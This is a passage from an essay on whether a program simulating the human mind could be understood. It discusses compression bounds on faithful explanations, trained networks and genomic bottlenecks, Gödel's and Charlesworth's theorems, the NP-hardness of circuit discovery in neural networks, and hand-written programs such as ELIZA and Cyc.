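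Suzuki and Wang take a different approach and start from the complexity of the world in which an AI system works. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any precision. Let Q(Y|X) be the probability that the system gives to the right output Y for the input X, and C(Y|X) the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. On average, apart from a constant and some logarithmic terms,

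−log Q(Y|X) + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ C(Y|X)

The explanation supplies the probabilities, and another −log Q(Y|X) bits are enough to pick out Y, so the two together are a program for Y. That number of bits is small if the system performs well. Suzuki and Wang conclude that no AI system can perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is completely faithful and short enough to understand.

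However, C(Y|X) can never be much more than the length of Y, because a program can contain Y and print it. If a system answers a question in 500 characters of 7 bits each, the right-hand side is at most about 3,500 bits. The inequality therefore cannot require an explanation longer than the answer, which people can read in a minute or two. A much longer output, such as a record of everything a person does in a lifetime, could raise the limit, but someone would still have to show that no short program could produce it from the person's circumstances.

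### The short recipe

The main objection to the compression premise is that a short recipe can produce a complicated result. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. The training also depends on a random seed, a number from which the computer generates the starting weights and the order of the examples. Anyone with the code, the data and the seed can repeat the training and get the same weights, provided that the computer does its arithmetic in exactly the same way. If W is the complete list of weights, then

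K(W) ≤ |code| + |data| + |seed| + c

where c covers the standard software that the code relies on.

The size of the data is a problem for this objection. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) trained a network with about 1.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes. The standard training set has 50,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels with three bytes per pixel. If the code is 100 lines of 80 characters, the figures are as follows.

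| Item | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Code | 64,000 |
| Random seed | 64 |
| Training images | 1,228,800,000 |
| Labels for the images | 200,000 |
| The weights themselves, at 32 bits each | 44,800,000 |

The recipe is about 27 times as long as the list of weights it was meant to shorten. It would be shorter than the list only if someone compressed the images to under 4 percent of their size. Making the code ten times as long would barely change the comparison. But for a person who already has the images and labels, the rest of the recipe is 64,064 bits, about 1/700 the length of the weights.

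How short the description is therefore depends heavily on whether the data count as part of it. For a person, the data would include everything they have ever seen and heard, and it would be odd to call that a compact description of their mind.

Some networks, however, need no outside data. A program can learn the board game Go by playing against itself, generating its own examples from the rules. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) uses this as an example of a simple rule with an interesting result: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. The upper limit on K(W) for such a network includes only the code, the seed, the rules and the standard software, however many weights it has, so the compression premise is false if the network is large enough.

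Lillicrap and Kording use Go as their example of something that is hard to describe briefly. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge a position in Go. People have long tried to capture the game in instruction books, largely without success, and any small set of rules leaves out a lot that would help a player improve.

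However, perfect play in Go has a very short description in Kolmogorov's sense. A short program can try every continuation to the end of the game and choose the best move. It would never finish, because there are more than 10^(10^48) possible games. Go seems to lack a description that is both short and fast enough to use. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which Suzuki and Wang acknowledge as a limitation of their theorem.

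### The recipe and the product

Lillicrap and Kording accept that people understand the recipe for a trained network, since people teach it to students and can adapt it to new problems. They doubt that the trained network itself has a compact description, mainly because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones, and nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. People recognise about 30,000 categories of object and know facts like these about each one.

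It's hard to say how much information this adds up to. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a person may know megabytes about each category, and certainly more than a few bytes. The 30,000 categories would take 30 gigabytes at one megabyte each, or 300 kilobytes, about the size of a short book, at ten bytes each. They also cite a surprisingly low estimate that people know about 1.5 megabytes of information about their own language.

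They also give some evidence from neural networks. In 2019, when they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't understand the compressed versions either. They say nobody they knew felt they understood how such networks work. This evidence is limited to the methods of the time, and they allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

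Lillicrap and Kording think it is misleading to compare describing a brain to describing a gas. A gas has far too many atoms to describe one by one, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict much of what it does. Its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry effects of events going back to birth. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough model could predict something like eye movements, and they mention that brains might be strongly modular or noisy, which would make them easier to understand than artificial networks.

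They therefore recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns and develops instead of trying to describe the finished result. This may be good advice, but understanding how a program is produced isn't the same as understanding the program. Someone who knows how the network is trained still has to train it and run it to find out whether it will mistake a particular dog for a cat, and even then they could not explain the answer in terms of the network's parts.

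### The genomic bottleneck

Animals also have a recipe that is short compared with the result. Zador calculates that the human genome's three billion units, called nucleotides, can hold no more than about a gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Specifying which of 10^11 neurons a connection leads to takes 37 bits, so a list of all 10^14 connections would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. At two bits per nucleotide, this is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold if every part of it described the brain. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. He infers that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections.

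The genome puts an upper limit on how complicated the inherited part of a brain can be. Cherniak compared the genome with an adult's knowledge, and Zador compares it with the brain's wiring. The limit is approximate because development also depends on the cells that read the genome, on the womb and on chance, so two brains with the same genome will differ in many of their connections. No short description could list all those differences, but a program that simulates the mind might not need them, since it has to reproduce human cognition and not the exact wiring of one brain.

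Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. If he's right, most of what a mouse does comes from a fairly short recipe in its genome. But he describes humans as an outlier because they spend so much time learning. He also thinks innate and learned knowledge work together: people seem to be born with circuits for processing faces, but have to learn which faces belong to whom. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that the genome also specifies the mechanisms of learning. The recipe for the abilities that nearly all people share could therefore be quite short, even if nobody can compress what a particular person knows.

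Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can specify a useful network. They gave every unit in a network a binary label and trained a second, much smaller network to predict the strength of the connection between any two units from their labels. They trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to approximate its weights, restarted the large one from this approximation, and repeated the process. Finally, they tested the large network using the weights generated by the small one, without further training.

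A small network of about 2,000 parameters generated a large one of about 600,000 that recognised handwritten digits. The large network was 94 percent accurate, compared with about 98 percent after ordinary training. With over a thousandfold compression, it was still 79 percent accurate. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a network compressed 92-fold was 76 percent accurate, compared with 89 percent after full training and 10 percent with random weights.

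The training kept restarting from the generated weights, which steered the large network towards solutions that a small one could describe, so these results do not show that ordinary trained networks are compressible. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for two other tasks, in which the generated weights were far more compressible than those from direct training but performed equally well. Compressible and incompressible networks may therefore be able to do the same job. This is some reason to hope that a program for a mind could be compact even if the human brain has no compact description, though the tasks in these experiments are very far from the whole of human cognition.

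### Short and comprehensible are different

Although 2,000 parameters are a much shorter description than 600,000, a person who read them all would probably still have no idea how the network recognises a seven. Even a description of a few bits can be hard to use. A *cellular automaton* is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so eight bits specify the whole rule.

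In the automaton Rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black and both the cell itself and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. If the row begins with only one black cell, that cell's later colours look as random as coin tosses. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many systems like this are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can find out what such a system will do without doing about as much computation as the system does. He relied largely on computer experiments rather than proofs about particular automata.

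Anyone can explain why a cell in Rule 30 is black by pointing to the three cells that determined its colour, and can trace those back in the same way. But if Wolfram is right, no one can predict the colour of a cell at the millionth step without working through something like a million steps. A mind's program with the same property would be unpredictable in the cases people most wanted to know about, even if its code fitted on a page.

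A system that is irreducible in its details may still be predictable at a coarser level. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some cellular automata become predictable when their cells are grouped into blocks and some of the detail inside each block is ignored. This is like describing a gas by its temperature. The same approach could work for a mind, but someone would have to find the right way to group its parts.

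A telephone directory, by contrast, is easy to understand but can have no short description. Suppose it lists a million people whose seven-digit numbers the telephone company assigned at random. Each number carries about 23 bits of information, so the directory almost certainly has no description much shorter than 23 million bits, even without the names. Yet a child can understand how it works and find any number in a minute.

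Suzuki and Wang hold that people cannot interpret an explanation that is too long, whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long text may be regular, such as "01" written a million times, and answer that such a text always has a short equivalent. This answer doesn't cover a telephone directory, which is irregular but still easy to understand. Its entries are independent, so a person who wants one number can ignore all the others.

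Some of what a person knows may be like this. If Cherniak's two million memories were mostly separate, the compression premise could be true of them without making the mind's program hard to understand. An investigator would look up only the few memories that mattered to a question.

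## Proofs that understanding is impossible or too costly

The length of a program's shortest description does not determine whether people can understand it, because short descriptions can be baffling and long ones can be simple. Other proofs address understanding more directly. Some are logical arguments that no mind can fully understand a program that reproduces it. Others show that certain explanations of a program may take impossibly long to find, even when they exist.

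### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, the logician Kurt Gödel argued that either no machine can match the human mind, even in pure mathematics, or humans could never conceive a proof that solves certain arithmetic problems, or both. The problems he had in mind are about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. Philosophers call his conclusion Gödel's disjunction.

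The argument uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A formal system S consists of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any S that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical statement, Con_S, which means that S is consistent. He proved that if S is consistent, Con_S is true but S cannot prove it.

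Suppose a machine could produce exactly the mathematics that people can prove. Some formal system S would then capture all of human mathematical reasoning. If that reasoning is consistent, Con_S is a true statement that people can never prove. The alternative, which is the other half of the disjunction, is that no such machine exists. Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but the logician Solomon Feferman thought Gödel claimed only the disjunction because he felt he had no conclusive proof of the stronger view.

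Gödel's argument requires people to reason without a single contradiction. It appears to limit self-understanding because Con_S would be a fact about the mind's own program. The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, gives the example of a colleague who once said that 91 is prime and later said that it is not. If 91 is prime, then either 91 or 4 is prime, and since 91 is not prime, 4 must be. The same steps prove any statement, including Con_S, so the argument fails for anyone who contradicts themselves even once in their life.

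Mathematicians do make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and most mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890. Gödel's argument also assumes that people reach mathematical conclusions only by applying formal rules, but the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's experiments suggest that they often reason by imagining situations. Turing said in 1947 that the theorems come close to showing that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent, but that they place no limit on the intelligence of a machine that can make mistakes.

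### Charlesworth's theorems

Charlesworth wanted a result that held for people who make mistakes. He replaced the formal system with an *agent*, which he defined as any function from a set of natural numbers to the natural numbers. The input encodes a question and the output encodes the answer. An agent can represent a person, a computer or a committee, and its answers may be wrong or contradict one another. Only its first answer to each question counts.

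The questions are *halting problems*, which ask whether a given program will eventually stop. They include questions from outside computing. Charlesworth points out in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The program never stops if and only if the theorem is true, which mathematicians took over 350 years to prove. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer every halting problem correctly.

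Charlesworth first published his comprehensibility theorem in 2006. Roughly, if an agent can deduce certain properties of a program that bear on whether the program's answers are correct, the agent can also deduce that the program fails on at least one halting problem that the agent settles with a correct proof. Deducing something here means proving it formally in a system that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves nothing false about it. An exact simulation of the agent would not fail on any such halting problem, so no agent can deduce those properties of its own simulation.

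The 2006 version of the theorem used the word "understand", which Charlesworth later dropped for clarity. The theorem concerns proofs about whether a program's answers are right, which is closer to verifying the program than to understanding it.

The theorem of 2016 does without proofs by the agent. Charlesworth calls it COAT, for "Computationalism-impossible Or 'Absolute' Truth". It states that at least one of the following holds for every agent:

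1. No program can accurately simulate the agent's answers.
2. There is a specific halting problem for which the agent cannot choose the true answer.

If the agent were asked whether each statement was true, it could be right about every true statement by always saying "true". Charlesworth therefore makes it choose between "this program halts" and "this program does not halt". The proof supposes that both claims in the list are false. Then a program exists that gives all the agent's answers, and those answers are right for every halting problem. That program would solve every halting problem, which contradicts Turing's result.

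Charlesworth also shows that anyone who had the simulation could mechanically construct a problem that the agent would fail to solve. The usual way is to write a new program, Contrary, that runs the simulation on the question "Does Contrary halt?" and then does the opposite of the answer.

| The agent's answer | What Contrary does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Contrary halts" | Runs forever | The answer is wrong |
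| "Contrary does not halt" | Halts | The answer is wrong |
| None | Waits forever | The agent never gives the true answer, "Contrary does not halt" |

Charlesworth concludes from this that either no program can simulate human cognition with full accuracy, or people cannot fully understand such a program. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) extends the conclusion to any finite group of people. The group, which may include computers to do the tedious work, counts as a single agent, like a chess team that may not take outside help.

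### What it means to master a program

The conclusion sounds much stronger than the theorem. In Charlesworth's sense, an agent fails to master a truth if it cannot choose that truth as its first answer to one particular question. Such questions are easy to construct. If a man is asked whether his next word will be "no", and he must reply "yes" or "no", he will be wrong either way, but nobody would conclude that he does not understand himself or the question.

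A woman asked about her own version of Contrary could understand it. She could explain that it contains a simulation of her and does the opposite of whatever she answers. She could say what it would do after each possible answer, and once she had answered, she would know she was wrong. A colleague could run the simulation and correctly predict what Contrary will do. The theorem shows only that her own first answer cannot be right. It does not limit ordinary explanations, such as why people forget names or why a child says "goed" instead of "went".

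The theorem is also too general to show that minds are especially hard to understand. Charlesworth's examples include a rock, which satisfies the second claim because it never answers questions and so cannot answer them correctly. A one-line program that always prints "halts" also satisfies the claim, even though it is easy to understand. The proof doesn't depend on the size or irregularity of a mind's program.

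A real person would face a more practical obstacle. Contrary contains the simulation, so it would be longer than the mind's program. If Cherniak was right that the mind's program would have a billion statements, the person would need more than 30 years just to read the question.

The extension to groups is weaker than it looks. Suppose that Turing's sixty programmers wrote a program that simulated somebody else. By the theorem, there is a question about the program that this person could not answer correctly, but the sixty might answer it easily. The question that the sixty could not answer correctly as a group would be about a program that simulated all of them working together. A program could also behave like a human without exactly matching any actual person, and then the theorem would not show that any particular person was unable to answer a question about it.

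Charlesworth bases his broader claim, that human cognition can never fully comprehend human cognition, on a standard from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth wrote that a person does not really understand something until after teaching it to a computer. Nobody could meet this standard for a mind that no program can simulate. That part of the argument does not apply if a program does simulate the mind. But Charlesworth adds that writing a program that learns from data does not meet Knuth's standard. He notes that programmers often write such programs because they do not fully understand how they themselves do something, such as sorting photographs.

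Yampolskiy claims that some AI decisions have no fully accurate explanation that people could completely understand. He calls this *incomprehensibility* and cites the comprehensibility theorem to support it. He reasons that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. This does not follow from the theorem, because an accountant can explain how she reached a figure without being able to prove that she never makes mistakes.

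He also argues that a human mind has only finitely many possible states, so it cannot fully understand a mind that has many more. But a mechanical counter with 10^20 wheels would have far more states than a brain, and anyone who understands a car's mileage counter would understand it. He further argues that an ideal explanation of a decision proves that the decision was correct. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves, but other proofs may be too long for anyone to read. This might be a problem for understanding a superintelligent system that is nearly always right. But people often make bad decisions, and an explanation of a bad decision cannot be a proof that it was correct.

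### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if it is logically possible for people to understand a program, finding the explanation could take too much computation. Researchers who study neural networks often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard this search is for a basic type of network whose units are arranged in layers. Large language models contain networks of this type.

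Their results use NP-hardness. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that there is no quick way to solve NP-hard problems.

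One of the problems they study asks for a *sufficient circuit*. Given a network M, an input x and a number u, the task is to find a set C of at most u neurons such that

C(x) = M(x)

where C(x) is the output when the rest of the network is missing. For instance, if a network labels a photograph "cat", the task might be to find twenty neurons that would give the same label by themselves. This problem is NP-hard.

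The obvious method is to try every set of neurons. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten. Cherniak's ideal computer, which performs each step in the time light takes to cross a proton, could test them all in about a second if each test took one step. But there are about 3.4 × 10^41 sets of twenty, and testing those would take it longer than the age of the universe. Faster methods may exist, but probably none is fast for every network. Restricting the search to networks with few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights does not remove the difficulty, even if the circuit must also be small.

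The problem gets harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. It is easy to check a circuit on one photograph by running it and comparing its label with the network's, but even checking it on all photographs could take impossibly long. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network in tests but behaves differently on other inputs.

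They obtained similar results for several other tasks. In the table, "intractable" means that no quick method works for every network unless every problem in NP has one. The results are for the simpler versions, in which the inputs are given in advance.

| Task | Exact solution | Close approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that gives the same output by itself | Intractable | Intractable |
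| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find a few neurons that change the output when held at a fixed level | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find a few neurons that produce another input's output when given their activity from that input | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find a few neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit | Intractable | Intractable |
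| Check that removing any few neurons from a chosen group leaves the output unchanged | Intractable, unless the group is small | Unknown |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Quick | Not needed |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it needs | Quick | Not needed |

An investigator might accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues show that probably no quick method can always find one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or as close to it in percentage terms as the investigator likes. Using randomness does not avoid the problem. These results alone do not rule out a quick method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size, which could still be useful.

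The last task in the table is easy because only one neuron in the circuit has to be shown to be essential. Someone can remove the neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is essential to it. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 tests. However, the circuit might contain 900 neurons, and the investigator might not know which of the other 899 were essential. Arthur Conmy and others developed a popular automated method that removes parts of a network one by one when their removal has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this method is well suited to finding circuits like the one described here, which would explain why it often gives useful results but leaves in unnecessary parts.

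### Hard cases and actual networks

An NP-hard problem is hard in its worst cases, but nobody has shown that trained networks are among those cases. Proofs of this kind typically turn a known hard puzzle into a network, so that finding the circuit would solve the puzzle. Training might never produce such a network. Adolfi and colleagues also show that any quick method probably fails in more than a small number of cases. But trained networks are a tiny minority of all possible networks, so a method could fail on a huge number of others and still work on every trained one.

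They accept that some trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easy, for example because many different circuits do the same job. But they think the evidence so far is against this. Existing methods often give conflicting results, and the circuits they find often fail to reproduce the network's behaviour. This is some evidence that the problem is hard in practice, though the methods could also just be poor. Researchers have found informative circuits in trained language models, so the search sometimes succeeds.

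NP-hard problems can also sometimes be solved in practice. The one-input version of the circuit problem can be translated into the problem of whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. That problem is NP-hard too, but programs called SAT solvers often handle it well. Adolfi and colleagues recommend trying these programs on circuits and looking for features of real networks that a method could exploit.

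It is also unclear how much finding the smallest circuit would contribute to understanding. If twenty neurons produce the label "cat" for one photograph, an investigator still has to work out what they do, and might be able to explain the behaviour just as well with a circuit of thirty. The hardness results therefore apply to one way of looking for an explanation. They are a good reason not to expect an automatic method that finds the best circuit in every network, but a mind's program could still have parts that people could find and understand.

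### Whether such a program could be built at all

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues apply computational complexity theory to an earlier stage, the making of the program. They imagine an engineer who can use any machine learning method and can collect examples of how people behave in various situations. The engineer must find a program, within a length limit, that behaves like a person in new situations at least slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that this task is intractable, and conclude that engineers cannot in practice produce human-like cognition by training on data.

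In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof assumes, without justification, that the pairs of situations and behaviours in the data could follow any pattern. Human behaviour follows only some patterns, and a learning method might succeed on those even if it fails in general. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the *inductive biases* of actual learning systems, their tendency to arrive at some solutions more readily than others.

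This objection seems right. Even if no method can learn every possible pattern, one might still learn the human pattern, just as finding circuits might not be hard in trained networks even though it is hard in networks in general. And even if van Rooij and colleagues were right, their result would only rule out training a program to simulate a mind. Engineers might still write one by hand or copy a brain.

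Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. If they are right, those methods are ruled out too, and there will never be a program that simulates the mind for anyone to understand. Rapaport objects that they rely on the limits of current mathematics. He also argues that artificial general intelligence aims to make something functionally equivalent to the brain, which may not require recreating the brain itself.

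## Programs written by hand: Weizenbaum and Cyc

None of these proofs shows that people could not understand an actual mind's program, so existing programs may be better evidence. Those written line by line should be the easiest to understand, since a person put in every rule. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976), an excerpt from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the programmer a creator of universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver". But another chapter of the book, "Incomprehensible Programs", argues that the people who wrote many large programs no longer understand them.

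Weizenbaum's best-known program, ELIZA, had the opposite problem. He wrote it in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* explains that ELIZA looked for keywords in each sentence a person typed and applied fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. The keyword "everybody" ranked above "I", so a complaint about everybody might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Many people who used ELIZA thought it understood them, but anyone who read Weizenbaum's description could see how simple it was.

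### Growth by repair

Weizenbaum (1975) describes how a program becomes incomprehensible. A skilled programmer can get a system working without much of a plan, but it becomes less stable as it grows. When a part fails unexpectedly, the programmer changes it until the visible trouble goes away. Nobody has a theory of the whole system, so the only way to find out what else the change will affect is to try it. The programmer then adds new features and spends the remaining time trying to find out why the old ones don't work properly.

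In the chapter on incomprehensible programs, Weizenbaum quotes a similar account from Marvin Minsky. Minsky wrote that when a program grows through patches its programmer only partly understands, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". He expected this to get worse once several programmers change the same program independently, each testing it on different examples. Such a program has no one programmer, which was Minsky's answer to the common claim that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do.

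Ronni Rosenberg, a student of Weizenbaum's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote her master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), on the problem. She explains why programmers keep patching a program instead of redesigning it. Tracking down a difficult bug can show them that they should have organised the whole program differently. But by then people are using it, and rebuilding it would be expensive and rather dull, so they fix the one fault. Many of the original programmers also move to other projects once the system is running, and their successors have to deal with problems in a design they did not choose.

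Most of the computer scientists Rosenberg spoke to could name an incomprehensible system of their own, often a large operating system. This suggests the problem was common, but it doesn't show how bad it was. Programmers kept those operating systems running, so they presumably understood at least some parts well enough to repair them.

### Comprehensible to whom

Rosenberg thought that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on how people use it and the standard by which they judge it, rather than on the system alone. An airline's reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. She was most concerned about *functionally incomprehensible* systems, which people cannot understand in relation to the problem they believe the systems are solving. She counted the people who design, maintain and use the programs as part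 of the system.

Checking a program's output by hand is rarely practical. Rosenberg quotes John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, as saying that someone on a salary of $25,000 a year could not afford to spend a week on what a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg thought it more realistic to have a theory of how the system behaves. Her example was MACSYMA, a huge program that solves integral calculus problems. If it reported that the integral of 2x was x³, a user could differentiate x³, get 3x² and know the answer was wrong without reading any of the code.

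However, the user could not work out from the calculus which instruction was at fault. Rosenberg accepted that the code of such a system might remain largely incomprehensible even to people with an excellent theory of what it was for. Users of MACSYMA could therefore predict its answers when it worked properly, but many could not have explained from its parts why it gave them. Understanding a mind's program requires both prediction and explanation, and nobody has a theory for predicting what a person will do that is as reliable as the calculus is for finding an integral.

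### Naur and the programmers' theory

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further and argued that a program's text could never contain everything its programmers understood about it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he described programming as building a theory. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of it corresponds to and why the piece is written as it is. They can also see how best to change the program to do something new.

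Naur's main evidence was a case involving a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. One group had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. The second group received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. It was highly motivated, but in several major proposals it ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. Instead, it proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Members of the first group saw this at once and could suggest simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

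The second group finished its compiler successfully with this help. Other programmers later took over the compiler without any contact with the first group. About ten years later, a member of the first group learned that the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

His other example was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for several years, and they relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew. The programmers who ran particular installations had documentation and full guidance on using the system, but they still regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

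Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and giving useful results. New programmers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it, much as people learn a musical instrument. He thought it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from the documents alone, and said a new team should usually throw the old program away and solve the problem afresh.

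Naur's cases do not support so strong a claim. Both come from his own experience or from what people involved told him, and neither was a controlled comparison. In the first case, the second group missed several good solutions while it was still designing its compiler, but it might have found them with more time. Naur says that an attempt at revival is at best costly and may produce a theory different from the original. A different theory could still be good enough to explain the program and predict what it will do.

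Turing's proposal that sixty programmers might write a thinking machine in fifty years looks harder in this light. Few of the sixty would still be there at the end, and those who left would have had to pass on what they knew in person. A program for the mind of the size Cherniak estimated would be about 5,000 times as long as Naur's monitoring system.

Naur's view also casts doubt on the comprehension premise. He held that programmers understand a program partly by seeing similarities, as people recognise faces or tunes, and that nobody could write these similarities down as rules. If so, people might understand some programs that have no compact description. But their knowledge would still have to fit in their heads, and a team would have to retain its knowledge when members left.

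### Accident and necessity

Cherniak thought that Weizenbaum's programs were incomprehensible because of how people happened to write them, and that a mind's program would be incomprehensible because of what a mind is. In principle, a good team could test whether a program is hard to understand because of how it was written by taking plenty of time to rewrite it. If so, the new version should be much easier to understand; otherwise, it will be about as hard as the old one.

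*The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's remark that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of "very robust theories". His student's examples were MACSYMA and DENDRAL. DENDRAL was based on a theory of mass spectrometry, which identifies chemicals from the masses of their fragments. On this view, whether people could understand a program that simulates the mind depends on whether there is a robust theory of the mind for it to model.

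Cherniak's distinction is useful but less sharp than it looks. Programmers may patch a program because they are careless or rushed, but also because nobody has a theory of what the program is supposed to do, in which case better habits would not help much. If evolution built the mind by adding one makeshift fix on top of another, the mind developed rather like Weizenbaum's programs. Programmers who tidied up those fixes might produce a better program, but it would no longer behave like a person.

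According to Rosenberg, designers who began to computerise the Bank of America in the late 1960s found that no complete set of rules governed its work. Staff had dealt with unusual transactions informally, often one case at a time. The designers needed rules, so the bank established some, which left its staff less room to make personal decisions. People who are trying to simulate the mind can't change it to suit their program in the way the bank changed its procedures.

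### Cyc

Douglas Lenat tried to write down common sense without waiting for a general theory of it. In 1984 he started the Cyc project at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its staff would write ordinary knowledge as logical statements, and a program called an inference engine would draw conclusions from them. Lenat's plan, which Cherniak mentions in a note, was to cover the facts and rules of thumb in a one-volume desk encyclopedia of 30,000 articles. He estimated that this would take about 300 programmer-years over a decade, which is two or three working days per article.

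A simple assertion in Cyc's language, with the punctuation slightly simplified, looks like this:

`(genls Dog Mammal)`

It means that every dog is a mammal. If Cyc also contains `(isa Fido Dog)`, which means that Fido is a dog, the inference engine can conclude `(isa Fido Mammal)`.

More interesting conclusions need more premises. Suppose someone searches a collection for pictures of happy people, and one picture has the caption "A man watches his daughter take her first step". The caption doesn't mention happiness, but the inference engine could find the picture if it had assertions that parents love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. Anyone who reads those three assertions can see why the search returned the picture, and that it would not have returned it if one of them had been missing.

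In a 1995 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Lenat reported that about a hundred person-years of work had produced roughly a million hand-written assertions about 100,000 concepts. Those person-years were a third of the planned effort, and the work of encoding common sense was far from finished. The project continued at the company Cycorp. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of assertions and had taken well over a thousand person-years.

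Two large changes to Cyc's design are relevant to whether people could understand it. First, its builders stopped trying to keep all the assertions consistent with one another. Vampires do not exist, yet Dracula is a vampire, and a person who talks about the novel needs both facts. The builders therefore divided the assertions into contexts, called microtheories. Each was supposed to be internally consistent but could contradict others, and a more specific context could inherit assertions from a more general one. Microtheories resemble the mental compartments that Cherniak thought might keep bugs from spreading. They also mean that someone who wants to predict Cyc's conclusions has to know which contexts it will use.

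The second change was to add special-purpose reasoners, because a general method of logical proof was far too slow. A reasoner that deals with categories can look up "dog" in a stored hierarchy instead of proving step by step that dogs are animals. Cyc eventually had more than a thousand such reasoners. They let its builders keep the assertions in a form that people could read while the computer worked with faster versions. But they also separated two questions: what follows from the assertions, and what the program will find in the time available. Someone could know every relevant assertion and still be unable to say what the program will find.

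### Predicting and correcting Cyc

Lenat believed that people could follow Cyc's reasoning but not a large neural network's. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the full reasoning behind a conclusion is always available, and that people can check where the knowledge used at each step came from. If they are right, Cyc's makers can explain its answers. When one is wrong, an engineer can read through the argument, find the false assertion and change it.

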